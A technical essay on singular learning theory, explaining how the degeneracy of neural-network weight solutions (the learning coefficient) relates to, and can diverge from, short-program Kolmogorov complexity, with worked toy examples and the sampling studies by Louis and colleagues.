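# When degenerate neural network solutions are not short programs

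## Two meanings of simplicity: degenerate weights and short programs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. Usually many settings of the weights fit that data about equally well, and most of the functions they compute would do badly on new data. Yet trained networks mostly do well on new data. A common explanation is that training leads to simple solutions.

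A neural network solution can be simple in two senses. It may be degenerate, meaning that many changes to the weights leave the network's behaviour nearly unchanged, or a short computer program may compute the same function. Degeneracy describes the neighbourhood of a point in the space of weights, while program length depends only on the function. No theorem shows that the two are equivalent, although researchers often expect them to go together and have good reasons to.

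### Weights, functions and solution sets

A simple network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so it computes f(x) = abx, a straight line through the origin with slope ab. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. The network's architecture, or layout, fixes this map before training begins.

Here the map is many-to-one, since the settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−4, −¼) all give f(x) = x. The solution set of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. For f(x) = x, this is the hyperbola ab = 1. For the zero function, it is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, because ab is zero exactly when at least one weight is zero.

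Suppose the data lie on a line of slope s, the inputs have an average square of 1, and the loss is the average squared error. Then L(a, b) = (ab − s)². For s = 1, moving along the hyperbola ab = 1 leaves the loss unchanged, and moving across it raises the loss quadratically. For s = 0, the loss is a²b². At the origin, changing a or b alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both together raises it as the fourth power of the distance. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Daniel Filan gives such points as the reason why one cannot simply factor out the redundancy. Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, answers that "symmetry" is too narrow a word for this and that "degeneracy" is better.

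A solution is degenerate if the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically in some direction away from it. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

### The learning coefficient

Over some two decades the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators built singular learning theory, a version of Bayesian statistics that covers singular models. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it near a single solution by measuring volume. Take a minimum of the loss and a small ball of weights around it. Allow the loss to exceed the minimum by a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights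 in the ball that stay within the tolerance. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is always a rational number, a consequence of a deep theorem in algebraic geometry, where the same quantity goes by the name of real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which sets the logarithmic correction. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the standard tightens, so the solution is more degenerate.

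Both numbers can be calculated for the two-weight network with a and b between −2 and 2. The weights that compute f(x) = x to within ε form a thin strip along the hyperbola, with an area of about 5.5·√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For the zero function, the region is a cross around the two axes, with an area of 4·√ε·(1 + log(4/√ε)). λ is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2. The cross has 6.7 times the area of the strip at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 11.7 times at ε = 10⁻¹². The crossing of the axes therefore gives the zero function an advantage that grows very slowly as ε shrinks.

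We can also interpret λ in terms of bits. The smaller the acceptable region, the more bits it takes to locate it inside the ball, and Lau and colleagues show that halving an already small tolerance requires about λ more bits. That is half a bit for the two-weight network and half a million bits for a regular model with a million weights.

A handful of rules covers the examples that matter most:

| Loss near the solution | λ | m |
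|---|---|---|
| w₁² + … + w_d² (a regular model with d weights) | d/2 | 1 |
| w₁² · w₂² · … · w_k² (a squared product of k separate weights) | 1/2 | k |
| w^(2p) (a squared p-th power) | 1/(2p) | 1 |
| g(u) + h(v), where u and v share no weights | λ of g plus λ of h | m of g plus m of h, minus 1 |

The rule for powers follows from the volume law, since w^(2p) is below ε exactly when |w| is below ε^(1/(2p)). *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the general rule for products of powers. λ is the smallest value of one over a weight's exponent, and m is the number of weights that attain it. In a squared product every exponent is 2, so all k weights tie and m = k. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4 and m = 1, because only w₂ attains the minimum.

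Lin also proves that when two parts of the loss share no weights, their λ's add, and so do their values of m − 1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the Bayesian integral over all the weights splits into a product of two integrals, whose logarithms add. A sum of d squares, each of a different weight, has λ = d/2, as in the regular case. The loss a²b² + c⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and m = 2. A weight that does not appear in the loss adds nothing to λ, which is why people often describe 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

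### Free energy

The learning coefficient matters for learning because of what it does to Bayesian probability. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ over the weights and then, after n examples, multiplies the density at each setting w by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. (The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, which for a model with Gaussian noise amounts to squared error.) The free energy of a region of weights is minus the log of the total that the region collects:

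F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior, that is, of the learner's probability after seeing the data. Watanabe's free energy formula, which *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) sets out alongside the volume law, gives its behaviour for large n:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

Here L is the loss of the best weights in the region on the data, and the remainder stays bounded in probability as n grows. The first term penalises bad fit and the second penalises a high λ. Because n grows faster than log n, the better-fitting solution eventually has the lower free energy, but this can take many examples. In Filan's interview, Murfet describes a landscape whose lowest point looks locally like a sum of ten squares, while a slightly higher minimum looks like a sum of only eight. Their learning coefficients are 5 and 4.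 If the losses differ by 0.001, the less accurate and more degenerate solution has the lower free energy (leaving constants aside) until n reaches about 9,100. When two solutions fit equally well, λ determines which has the lower free energy, and if their λ's are equal, m does.

Recent work calls a solution with low λ favoured in this sense. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, use the idea to interpret grokking, the abrupt change from memorising to generalising that some networks undergo late in training. They cite the theory's result that regions with a lower λ gather more posterior mass and have a lower expected error on new data. The theory establishes this for Bayesian learners, but networks in practice learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Lau and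 colleagues say only that they suspect λ plays a similar role there.

### Degeneracy is neither flatness nor size

A degenerate solution need not be a wide, gentle basin. Consider two loss functions over weights x and y, both between −1 and 1. Landscape A is 1,000,000·x², and landscape B is 0.01·(x² + y²).

Sharpness is the amount by which the loss or the output changes under a small random change of the weights. Changing each weight by a random amount of typical size 0.01 raises the loss by 100 on average in A and by 0.000002 in B, so A is fifty million times sharper. But A does not depend on y, so it has a perfectly flat direction and a λ of 1/2, while B is regular with λ = 1. Measured by the exponent λ, A is therefore more degenerate than B, even though it is much sharper.

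Volume at a fixed tolerance is another quantity, and whether A or B has more of it depends on the tolerance. At ε = 0.01, the acceptable region has an area of 0.0004 in A and 3.14 in B. At ε = 10⁻¹², A's region is about thirteen times larger than B's. The two areas are equal at ε ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, A's free energy would drop below B's only after about eight billion examples. The formula for free energy remains correct, but it leaves out the constants, and constants this large can outweigh λ at any practical sample size.

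Several writers have tried to distinguish these quantities. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023) argues against estimating the size of a basin from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, as it does for most networks, the estimate is infinite, and adding a small constant to make it finite hides what it was meant to measure. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues find that degeneracy, not curvature, makes the leading contribution to how far a network can be compressed. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume itself at a given tolerance, partly because that still makes sense for networks far from any minimum.

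A drawback of that choice is that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates in weight space can alter the volume at any given tolerance, but Lau and colleagues prove that it does not change λ or m. Near the solution, such a change stretches volumes by a factor between two fixed bounds, so it can affect c but not the exponent.

Murfet's own reading of λ is "microscopic", in that λ determines how much log-volume is lost when a nearly correct solution improves slightly. Suppose a learner has weights with an excess loss below 1/n, and the next example lowers the threshold to 1/(n + 1). By the volume law (with m = 1), the acceptable region shrinks by a factor of (n/(n + 1))^λ, which reduces its log-volume by about λ/n. Summed over the first n examples, these reductions come to about λ log n, the second term of the free energy. The overall size of the basin enters only through the constant.

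### Program length

The other notion of simplicity comes from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object or, if the object is a function, computes it. The program runs on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

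K depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem bounds how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the two values of K differ by at most c for every object. This is because U can run any V-program if an interpreter for V is placed in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the program.

Parity is the standard example of a function with low K. It tells whether a string of bits has an even or an odd number of 1s. A program for it starts with the answer "even", reads the bits in turn and switches the answer each time it reads a 1. This takes a few lines of code, which work for strings of any length. A program for strings of one particular length n must also include n, which takes little more than log₂ n bits. Neural networks often have great trouble learning parity.

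An arbitrary yes-or-no function on 20-bit strings can be written as a table of 1,048,576 one-bit answers. For most such functions, no program is much shorter than the table, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

K has two recurring limitations. First, no algorithm computes it in general. Any program for an object gives an upper bound on K, but proving that no shorter program exists is usually infeasible. Second, the constant c in the invariance theorem matters for small objects. Whether the zero function has a shorter program than x² may depend on the machine, since the difference could well be smaller than c. Comparisons are reliable when the gap is large, or when it grows without limit along a family of functions, as the gap between parity and a typical table does when the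 strings get longer.

K, the length of a function's shortest program, is the same at every point of a solution set because every point computes the same function. The learning coefficient λ can vary within the set. For example, a network that computes f(x) = a²bx gives the zero function wherever a = 0 or b = 0, and the loss for that target is a⁴b². Near the point a = 0, b = 1, the loss behaves like a⁴ and λ is 1/4, while near a = 1, b = 0, it behaves like b² and λ is 1/2.

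Murfet drew the contrast in reply to Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), in which Skalse objects that a low λ need not go with a simple function. On Murfet's account, K is an absolute measure of the information needed to specify a machine on the tape of a universal computer. The learning coefficient measures the information needed, per sample, to refine nearly correct weights inside one particular network, so it is relative to that network. Murfet thinks the two notions are related but not the same.

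### Why one might expect them to agree

*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), Jesse Hoogland's early introduction to the theory for AI safety researchers, expresses the expectation that the two meanings of simplicity agree as a chain of equivalences: complex singularities ⟺ fewer parameters ⟺ simpler functions ⟺ better generalisation. A singularity here is a point where the set of minimum-loss weights is not smooth, like the crossing of the axes in the two-weight network. Some flat directions come with the architecture and are present almost everywhere. Hoogland sets these aside as uninteresting, so the chain concerns only those that a network can gain or lose during training.

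The first link is close to a theorem, provided "fewer parameters" means a lower λ. The last link is Occam's razor, which holds or fails depending on what the world is like. The middle link, from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions, is the doubtful one if "simpler" means a shorter program. Neither the volume law nor the free energy formula involves programs.

Still, unused weights give the middle link strong intuitive support. Take a hidden unit with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and set the outgoing weight to zero. The unit now has no influence on the output, so all 100 incoming weights can move freely without changing the function. Someone who writes the network out as a program can leave out the unit and its 101 numbers. In a regular model those 101 weights would add 50.5 to λ. With the unit switched off they add at most 1/2, for the outgoing weight. Switching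 off the unit thus creates flat directions and also shortens the program, so it's natural to think that a network with many such units must be computing something simple. Lau and colleagues also find this idea appealing. They insist that λ measures complexity for a particular model and not the complexity of the task itself, but they remark that a network's weights seem closer to source code than to tuning constants. They also leave open the possibility that λ may not depend so much on the model for neural networks.

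A solution can also be degenerate without having unused weights. If the loss near a solution is w⁴, then λ is 1/4, half of what it would be for w². Any change to w still raises the loss, though more slowly at first, so a programmer could not leave w out. Murfet's *Simple versus Short* (2024) makes the general point that using fewer parameters does lower the complexity that Bayesian learning penalises, but that the usual story equating this complexity with description length is "incomplete".

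## What a large volume of weights proves about program length

If a function takes up a large share of the weight space, then a short program computes it, at least given the architecture. This part of the usual account has a proof, which turns the weights into a code. The proof does not show the converse, that a function with a short program takes up a large share of the weight space, and this determines how degeneracy and program length can fail to match.

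### The coding argument

A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the argument in two steps. A program for f can first describe the architecture and then name the region of weights that computes f. If each bit of the name cuts the weight space in half, a region that holds a share P(f) of the prior should take about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to name. The shortest program for f cannot be longer than this one, so

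K(f) ≤ K(architecture) + log₂(1/P(f)) + constant

K(architecture) covers everything needed to run the network, including the prior over its weights and the precision of its numbers. The additive constant depends only on the universal machine. If the weights that compute a function hold a millionth of the prior probability, the function's shortest program is therefore at most about 20 bits longer than K(architecture) plus the constant.

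In a footnote, the commenter admits to being unsure about the second step. Suppose the weight space is a 1,000 × 1,000 square. A single 10 × 10 square inside it has the same total area as a hundred 1 × 1 squares scattered at random. Isolating the large square takes about 13 halvings, but isolating any one of the small squares takes about 20. The commenter has the same worry about a thin diagonal strip, which is hard to isolate with cuts parallel to the axes.

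A program can avoid describing the region of weights by identifying the function directly. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) points to the Shannon–Fano–Elias code as a way to do this. Suppose each weight can take only finitely many values. The program runs through every possible setting of the weights, works out which function each one computes, and adds up the prior probability P(f) of each function f. It then lays the functions end to end along a line of length 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. A binary fraction of at most log₂(1/P(f)) + 2 bits is enough to identify the segment of f. This bound is the same whether the weights that compute f form one piece or a hundred, because the program has already added the pieces together. The scattered squares therefore still need only 13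 bits, since the program doesn't have to be told which square the weights are in.

This program would be hopelessly slow, because a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 settings to run through, but running time does not count towards K.

### Levin's theorem and its missing half

The inequality is a relative of the coding theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974. Feed random bits to a universal machine whose programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Let P(x) be the probability that the machine outputs x. Then

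2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant)

The upper bound follows from the same coding argument. The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and the probability that the random bits begin with that program is 2^(−K(x)). On a universal machine, therefore, an output has a high probability if and only if it has a short program, up to a constant factor in the probability.

For a network with random weights, the upper bound still holds but the lower one does not. The weights are not programs for a universal machine, and the architecture may be unable to express a function compactly, or at all, even if the function takes one line of code. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. To compute it, the perceptron would need w₁ + b and w₂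 + b to be positive, which makes their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, positive. It would also need b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or negative, but these add up to the same sum, which would then be zero or negative. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so exclusive-or has no region of weight space even though its program is very short.

If a function occupies a large region of weight space, it has a short program given the architecture. The converse does not follow, and no theorem rules out a simple function that occupies only a tiny region. A complex function can occupy a large region only if the architecture itself has a long description.

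Louis (2025) notes in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that the bound would hold even if every function were equally likely, so it does not require a network to favour simple functions. It does rule out a strong preference for the most complex ones. As the commenter explains, if a network can compute N functions, at least one of them needs about log₂ N bits. That function's share cannot exceed the average, 1/N, by more than a constant factor, which again includes the complexity of the architecture.

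### Real-valued weights and limited precision

With real-valued weights, P(f) can be zero. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the settings that compute f(x) = x form a hyperbola, which has no area, so log₂(1/P(f)) is infinite and the bound is useless. Networks that give yes-or-no answers mostly avoid this problem, because small changes to the weights usually leave every answer the same. For continuous outputs, the argument has to count all weight settings whose outputs match f to within some tolerance.

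Suppose the weights that match f with a root-mean-square error of at most r, which we call the r-neighbourhood of f, make up a fraction V of the prior. A program can build a list of functions, adding a function only if its r-neighbourhood makes up at least V of the prior and does not overlap the neighbourhood of any function already listed. The list can therefore hold at most 1/V functions. Once no more functions can be added, the neighbourhood of f must overlap a listed one, so some listed function lies within 2r of f. Specifying its position in the list takes about log₂(1/V) bits, plus a few more to state r and V. A large r-neighbourhood thus guarantees a short program for a close approximation to f, though not for f itself.

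This bound grows by about λ bits, where λ is the learning coefficient, each time ε = r², the tolerance on the loss, halves. In the two-weight network with ε = 10⁻⁶, log₂(1/V) is 11.5 bits for f(x) = x and 8.7 bits for the zero function.

The commenter suggests, loosely, that K(f) might be at most a fixed multiple of λ. The two-weight network shows that this cannot be literally true. Every nonzero slope has λ = 1/2. A slope of 1 has a short program, but most slopes take about 66 bits to write to twenty decimal places, and more bits for more places. λ limits how fast the description grows with precision, but does not limit its total length.

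### A random polynomial built into the architecture

A model with a complicated architecture can make a complex function more degenerate than a simple one. Let R be a fixed polynomial with 100 random coefficients between −1 and 1, and let the model be

f(x) = R(x) + θ₀³ + θ₁³x + θ₂³x² + … + θ₉₉³x⁹⁹

The weights are the hundred θ's. R is part of the architecture, so training cannot change it. We assume that the data contain at least 100 different inputs, which is enough to tell all such polynomials apart.

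The model computes R when every θⱼ is zero. Near that point the loss behaves like the sum of the θⱼ⁶, up to constant factors. Each weight contributes 1/6 to the learning coefficient, so λ(R) = 100/6 ≈ 16.7. The model computes the zero function when each θⱼ³ cancels the corresponding coefficient of R. Since these coefficients are not zero, small changes in θⱼ change θⱼ³ roughly in proportion, so the loss is quadratic in every direction and λ = 100/2 = 50. Measured by λ, the random polynomial R is therefore far simpler than the zero function.

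If the weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and every coefficient must be right to within a millionth, the region for R takes up 2^−664 of the volume, and the region for the zero function about 2^−2050. Writing R down to the same accuracy takes about 2,000 bits, far more than 664, but this doesn't contradict the coding bound because the description of the architecture already contains R. The zero function's region is so small because its weights must specify all of R's coefficients to cancel them.

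Such a model is contrived, and the loophole is narrow for ordinary architectures. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimates that the description of a reasonable architecture grows only as the logarithm of the number of input bits n, while a typical yes-or-no function of those bits takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. The loophole is wider when someone freezes a large trained network and trains only a small addition to it, because the frozen weights then count as part of the architecture.

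### Sampling random networks

The coding bound leaves open how strongly actual networks favour simple functions. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and his collaborators have tried to measure this. Their starting point is a practical version of the bound, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for many kinds of systems:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

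Here K̃ is a computable estimate of K, and a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on the output x.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a single yes-or-no output. The inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. They drew between ten million and ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. They estimated a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string of bits and computing the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure, based on a standard data compression method, counts the new phrases a compressor has to store as it reads the string, so repetitive strings score low.

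The functions that appeared most frequently all had low complexity. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability proportional to 1/r. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample covers only a small part of this range, because ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability much below 10⁻¹⁰. The average function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

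Louis explains that for a very simple network, a perceptron without the constant term b, every possible number of 1s in the table of answers is exactly equally likely. With seven inputs, that number ranges from 0 to 127. The function that always answers 0 is the only one with no 1s, so it has a probability of 1/128, while all the functions with 64 1s share a probability of 1/128.

The constant a, the slope of the bound, determines how total probability is spread across levels of complexity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of 2^(−aK), together they have 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. With a = 0.5, functions of complexity 100 together have 2^40 times as much as functions of complexity 20, so a randomly chosen network almost always computes something complex, even though each simple function is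 still more probable than each complex one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that in networks that generalise well, the bias towards simple functions exactly offsets the growth in the number of complex ones.

They varied the preference for simple functions by moving the network between two regimes. In the ordered regime, similar inputs become more similar as they pass through the layers, and in the chaotic regime, small differences grow. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports a slope of 1 in the ordered regime and less than 1 in the chaotic one, where the networks generalised poorly. Larger initial weights push a network towards the chaotic regime, though according to Louis this happens with activation functions such as tanh and not with ReLU, which Valle Pérez and colleagues used.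 In deep chaotic networks, the distribution over functions becomes nearly uniform. The coding bound holds in both regimes, so it cannot explain the preference for simple functions in the ordered regime.

All of these measurements use random weights, and training might give different results. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two on their small network, using training sets of 118 of the 128 inputs. Two training methods found particular functions about as often as an approximation to Bayesian sampling predicted, though with some scatter. The comparison excluded ordinary stochastic gradient descent because it did not fit the training data perfectly.

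### Simple functions that rarely come up

When researchers plot probability against complexity for such systems, the points usually form a triangle, because complex outputs are never common while simple outputs range from very common to extremely rare. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every system they examined, and they recommend expecting them by default.

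The cause is usually something that the particular system does badly. One example is a machine with five internal states that reads random bits and writes 30 bits of output. Fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s is a very simple string, but producing it requires counting to fifteen, and the machine has too little memory to do that by itself. It writes the string only if its input happens to be arranged the right way. The commenter on Skalse's post makes a similar point about neural networks, that a program with a loop may be short but hard to express in a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers.

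In their 2019 paper, Dingle and colleagues show that the inputs behind such outputs must themselves be special. For a neural network, these inputs are the weights. Any weight setting that computes a function f can be described by specifying f and then giving the setting's position in a list of all those that compute f. If f is simple and the list is short, this description is short too. They studied a seven-input perceptron whose weights take up 24 bits. If, for example, a function has a 5-bit description given the architecture and only four weight settings compute it, then 7 bits are enough to specify any of the four (ignoring constants). Few 24-bit strings can be compressed so much, so random weights are unlikely to be among them.

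Dingle and colleagues also prove a limit on the total probability of all such outputs. If an output's probability is at least Δ bits below the bound, it is at most 2^(−Δ) times 2^(−K). For self-delimiting programs, the values of 2^(−K) for all outputs add up to at most 1, so the total probability of these outputs is at most 2^(−Δ), times a constant that was typically between 10 and 100 in the systems they measured. For outputs at least 20 bits below the bound, the total is at most about one in ten thousand.

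Random sampling makes simplicity and probability look more closely related than they are across all functions. Alaskandarani and Dingle tested this by guessing that the simpler of two outputs was more probable, where chance alone would be right 50% of the time. For a finite-state machine, the guess was right 79% of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, but only 63% when the pairs were drawn uniformly from the list of possible outputs. For RNA molecules, where the inputs are genetic sequences and the outputs are folded shapes, the figures were 78% and 71%.

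This matters for Skalse's own explanation of why neural networks generalise. Skalse proposes that a function's probability under random weights is roughly 2^(−K), which would require both halves of Levin's theorem. In the discussion, Skalse says only that the bias correlates with K for typical problems, and the sampling experiments support this weaker claim. As the commenter argues, any architecture with a short description, even one that generalises badly, gives little volume to very complex functions. We still need to explain why neural networks seem to give substantial volume to more of the simple functions that people care about.

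### What Lempel-Ziv complexity can show about K

A low Lempel-Ziv complexity is good evidence of a low K for long strings, because a program can consist of the compressed string and a decompressor. This gives no useful bound on K for the 128-bit strings in the sampling experiment, since any such string fits into 16 characters of text, which is less than it takes to write a decompressor or describe a neural network. The experiment shows that the functions a random network computes most often are regular in a way that a simple compressor can detect, which the coding bound does not guarantee. It does not test the bound itself, because the constants would be much larger than the other terms for strings this short.

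A high Lempel-Ziv complexity is much weaker evidence about K. The digits of π have a high Lempel-Ziv complexity, although a short program generates them. The same can be true of a random network's outputs. Suppose a computer uses a pseudorandom number generator to choose the weights of ten billion networks with 20 yes-or-no inputs. Each network's table of answers has about a million entries, and some tables may look patternless. But a program can reproduce any of them from the code for the network, the generator's starting value and the table's position in the sample, which takes at most 34 bits. Together these might take a few thousand bits.

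Patterns missed by the compressor cannot explain the simple but improbable outputs. As Alaskandarani and Dingle point out, missing a pattern makes the compressor overestimate an output's complexity, which would put points above the bound, not below it. A measure that is too coarse could create some spurious spread by giving the same score to outputs of different complexity, but simple, improbable outputs also appear with other measures and in systems small enough to check every input.

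Other measures can disagree with K more systematically. Mingard studied a simplified network with discrete weights and found that it strongly favours functions with a short disjunctive normal form, a formula that joins groups of conditions with "or". The shortest such formula for parity on n bits has 2^(n−1) groups. A network biased towards short formulas is therefore biased against parity, even though a very short program can compute it.

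Networks can also pick up regularities that Lempel-Ziv complexity misses. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on functions that other random networks had generated. Some of these functions had the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the network still predicted the outputs left out of training better than chance. On truly random functions, it did no better than chance.

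## Degeneracy that comes from permutation and rescaling

Much of a neural network's degeneracy comes from its architecture, whatever function the network computes. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. This is a generic symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves the function the same at almost every weight setting. Generic symmetries enlarge the solution sets of both simple and complex functions. They help distinguish functions only at special weights, such as those where a unit is idle or duplicates another.

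### Permutations and sign flips

If all the hidden units in a layer use the same activation function, the fixed curve that turns a unit's summed input into its output, then swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the sum the next layer receives. There are H! ways to order H units, so a solution with H different units has H! copies in weight space.

The loss has the same shape around every permuted copy of a solution. λ describes the neighbourhood of a single solution, so it does not depend on the number of copies. Their total volume is H! times the volume of one, which lowers the free energy of the whole solution set by log H!. For H = 10, that is 15.1 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A difference of 1/2 in λ changes the free energy by ½·log n, which is 6.9 nats at a million examples and would exceed the effect of the permutations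 only above about 13 trillion examples.

This constant is large, but it is the same for every function that needs H different units, whether the weights follow a pattern or look random, so it does not favor one such function over another. If two units have identical weights, swapping them changes nothing, and the number of copies falls to H!/2. The count is therefore highest when all the units differ, which does not indicate a simple function.

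For a function that needs fewer than H units, the copies are no longer separate. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, report a theorem by Şimşek and others on tanh networks. If such a network has no superfluous units, adding one spare unit to each layer joins all its permuted copies into a single connected set. The spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of unit 1. Unit 1's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the spare, which leaves unit 1 idle. Unit 1 then takes over from unit 2 in the same way, and unit 2 takes over from the original spare. This swaps units 1 and 2 without changing the function at any point.

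Tanh units have a second symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Each unit doubles the number of copies, so ten tanh units add 6.9 nats to the 15.1 from permutations. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, if there are no idle or duplicated units, two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if they differ by permutations and sign flips. The solutions for such a function are isolated points, and at generic weights λ has its regular value, half the number of weights.

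### Rescaling and attention

A ReLU unit outputs its summed input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the effect. The same works for any positive factor, so each unit has a continuous curve of equivalent weight settings and adds one flat direction. The hyperbola ab = 1 from the two-weight network is the smallest example, and it is why λ is 1/2 there instead of 1.

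*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) states that in simple cases, where the solution set is locally a smooth surface, λ is half the number of directions that lead away from it. Each flat direction therefore lowers λ by 1/2. A network with 10 inputs, 100 ReLU units with biases and one output without a bias has 1,200 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have a λ of 600. The 100 rescalings reduce this to 550, but they do so for almost every function that uses all 100 units, so they give no reason to prefer one such function to another.

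Rescaling can still affect the constant in the volume law. If a and b lie between −2 and 2, the region for slope s has an area of about 4·log(4/|s|)·√ε. That is 5.5·√ε for a slope of 1 and 24·√ε for a slope of 0.01, because more of the hyperbola for 0.01 fits inside the square. The log of the area is therefore about 1.5 nats higher for the smaller slope. This effect favors small slopes and has little to do with short programs, since the slopes 0.01 and 0.010274913 have almost the same area even though the second takes more digits to write.

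Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have larger symmetries of this type. An attention head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute how much each word draws on the others. The result depends only on the product of the two matrices, so it stays the same if we multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. If the head has width k, this creates k² flat directions. The head's value and output matrices have the same freedom.

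The table lists the main symmetries in the survey by Zhao and colleagues and shows how each affects λ at generic weights. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's input to a standard spread, and softmax turns a layer's outputs into probabilities.

| Change of weights | Result | Effect on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder H hidden units | H! copies | none |
| Flip the signs of H tanh units | 2^H copies | none |
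| Rescale H ReLU units | H flat directions | −H/2 |
| Rescale the weights into H batch-normalised units | H flat directions | −H/2 |
| Add the same vector to every row of a softmax layer with n inputs | n flat directions | −n/2 |
| Mix the query and key matrices of a head of width k | k² flat directions | −k²/2 |
| Mix the value and output matrices of a head of width k | k² flat directions | −k²/2 |
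| Reorder h attention heads | h! copies | none |

In a transformer that represents each word with 768 numbers, a head of width 64 has 196,608 weights. The two kinds of mixing create 8,192 flat directions among these weights, which lowers λ by 4,096, again for almost every function.

In Filan's interview, Murfet calls permutation and rescaling symmetries the "boring generic symmetries". They are enough to make a network singular, but Murfet says they wouldn't matter much if they were the only source of degeneracy. In Murfet's view, the theory is interesting because different regions of weight space have different kinds of degeneracy. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* similarly distinguishes symmetries from redundancies (parts of a network that no training example uses), though the flat directions in its polynomial model come from rescaling weights that multiply together.

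### Idle, duplicated and mergeable units

At special weights, a network can have flat directions that generic weights lack. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer consists of straight pieces. Each unit contributes a·ReLU(wx + b), which puts a kink at x = −b/w and changes the slope there by a·|w|. For an ordinary unit, moving the kink or changing its size alters the function, and only the rescaling leaves it unchanged. The unit's three weights therefore add 1 to λ.

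Now suppose the function is straight where the unit has its kink. The change of slope must be zero, so a = 0, and the kink can slide along the straight piece without effect. Both w and b are free, and the unit adds only 1/2. If the kink slides beyond the data so that the unit never switches on, a becomes free as well and the unit adds nothing.

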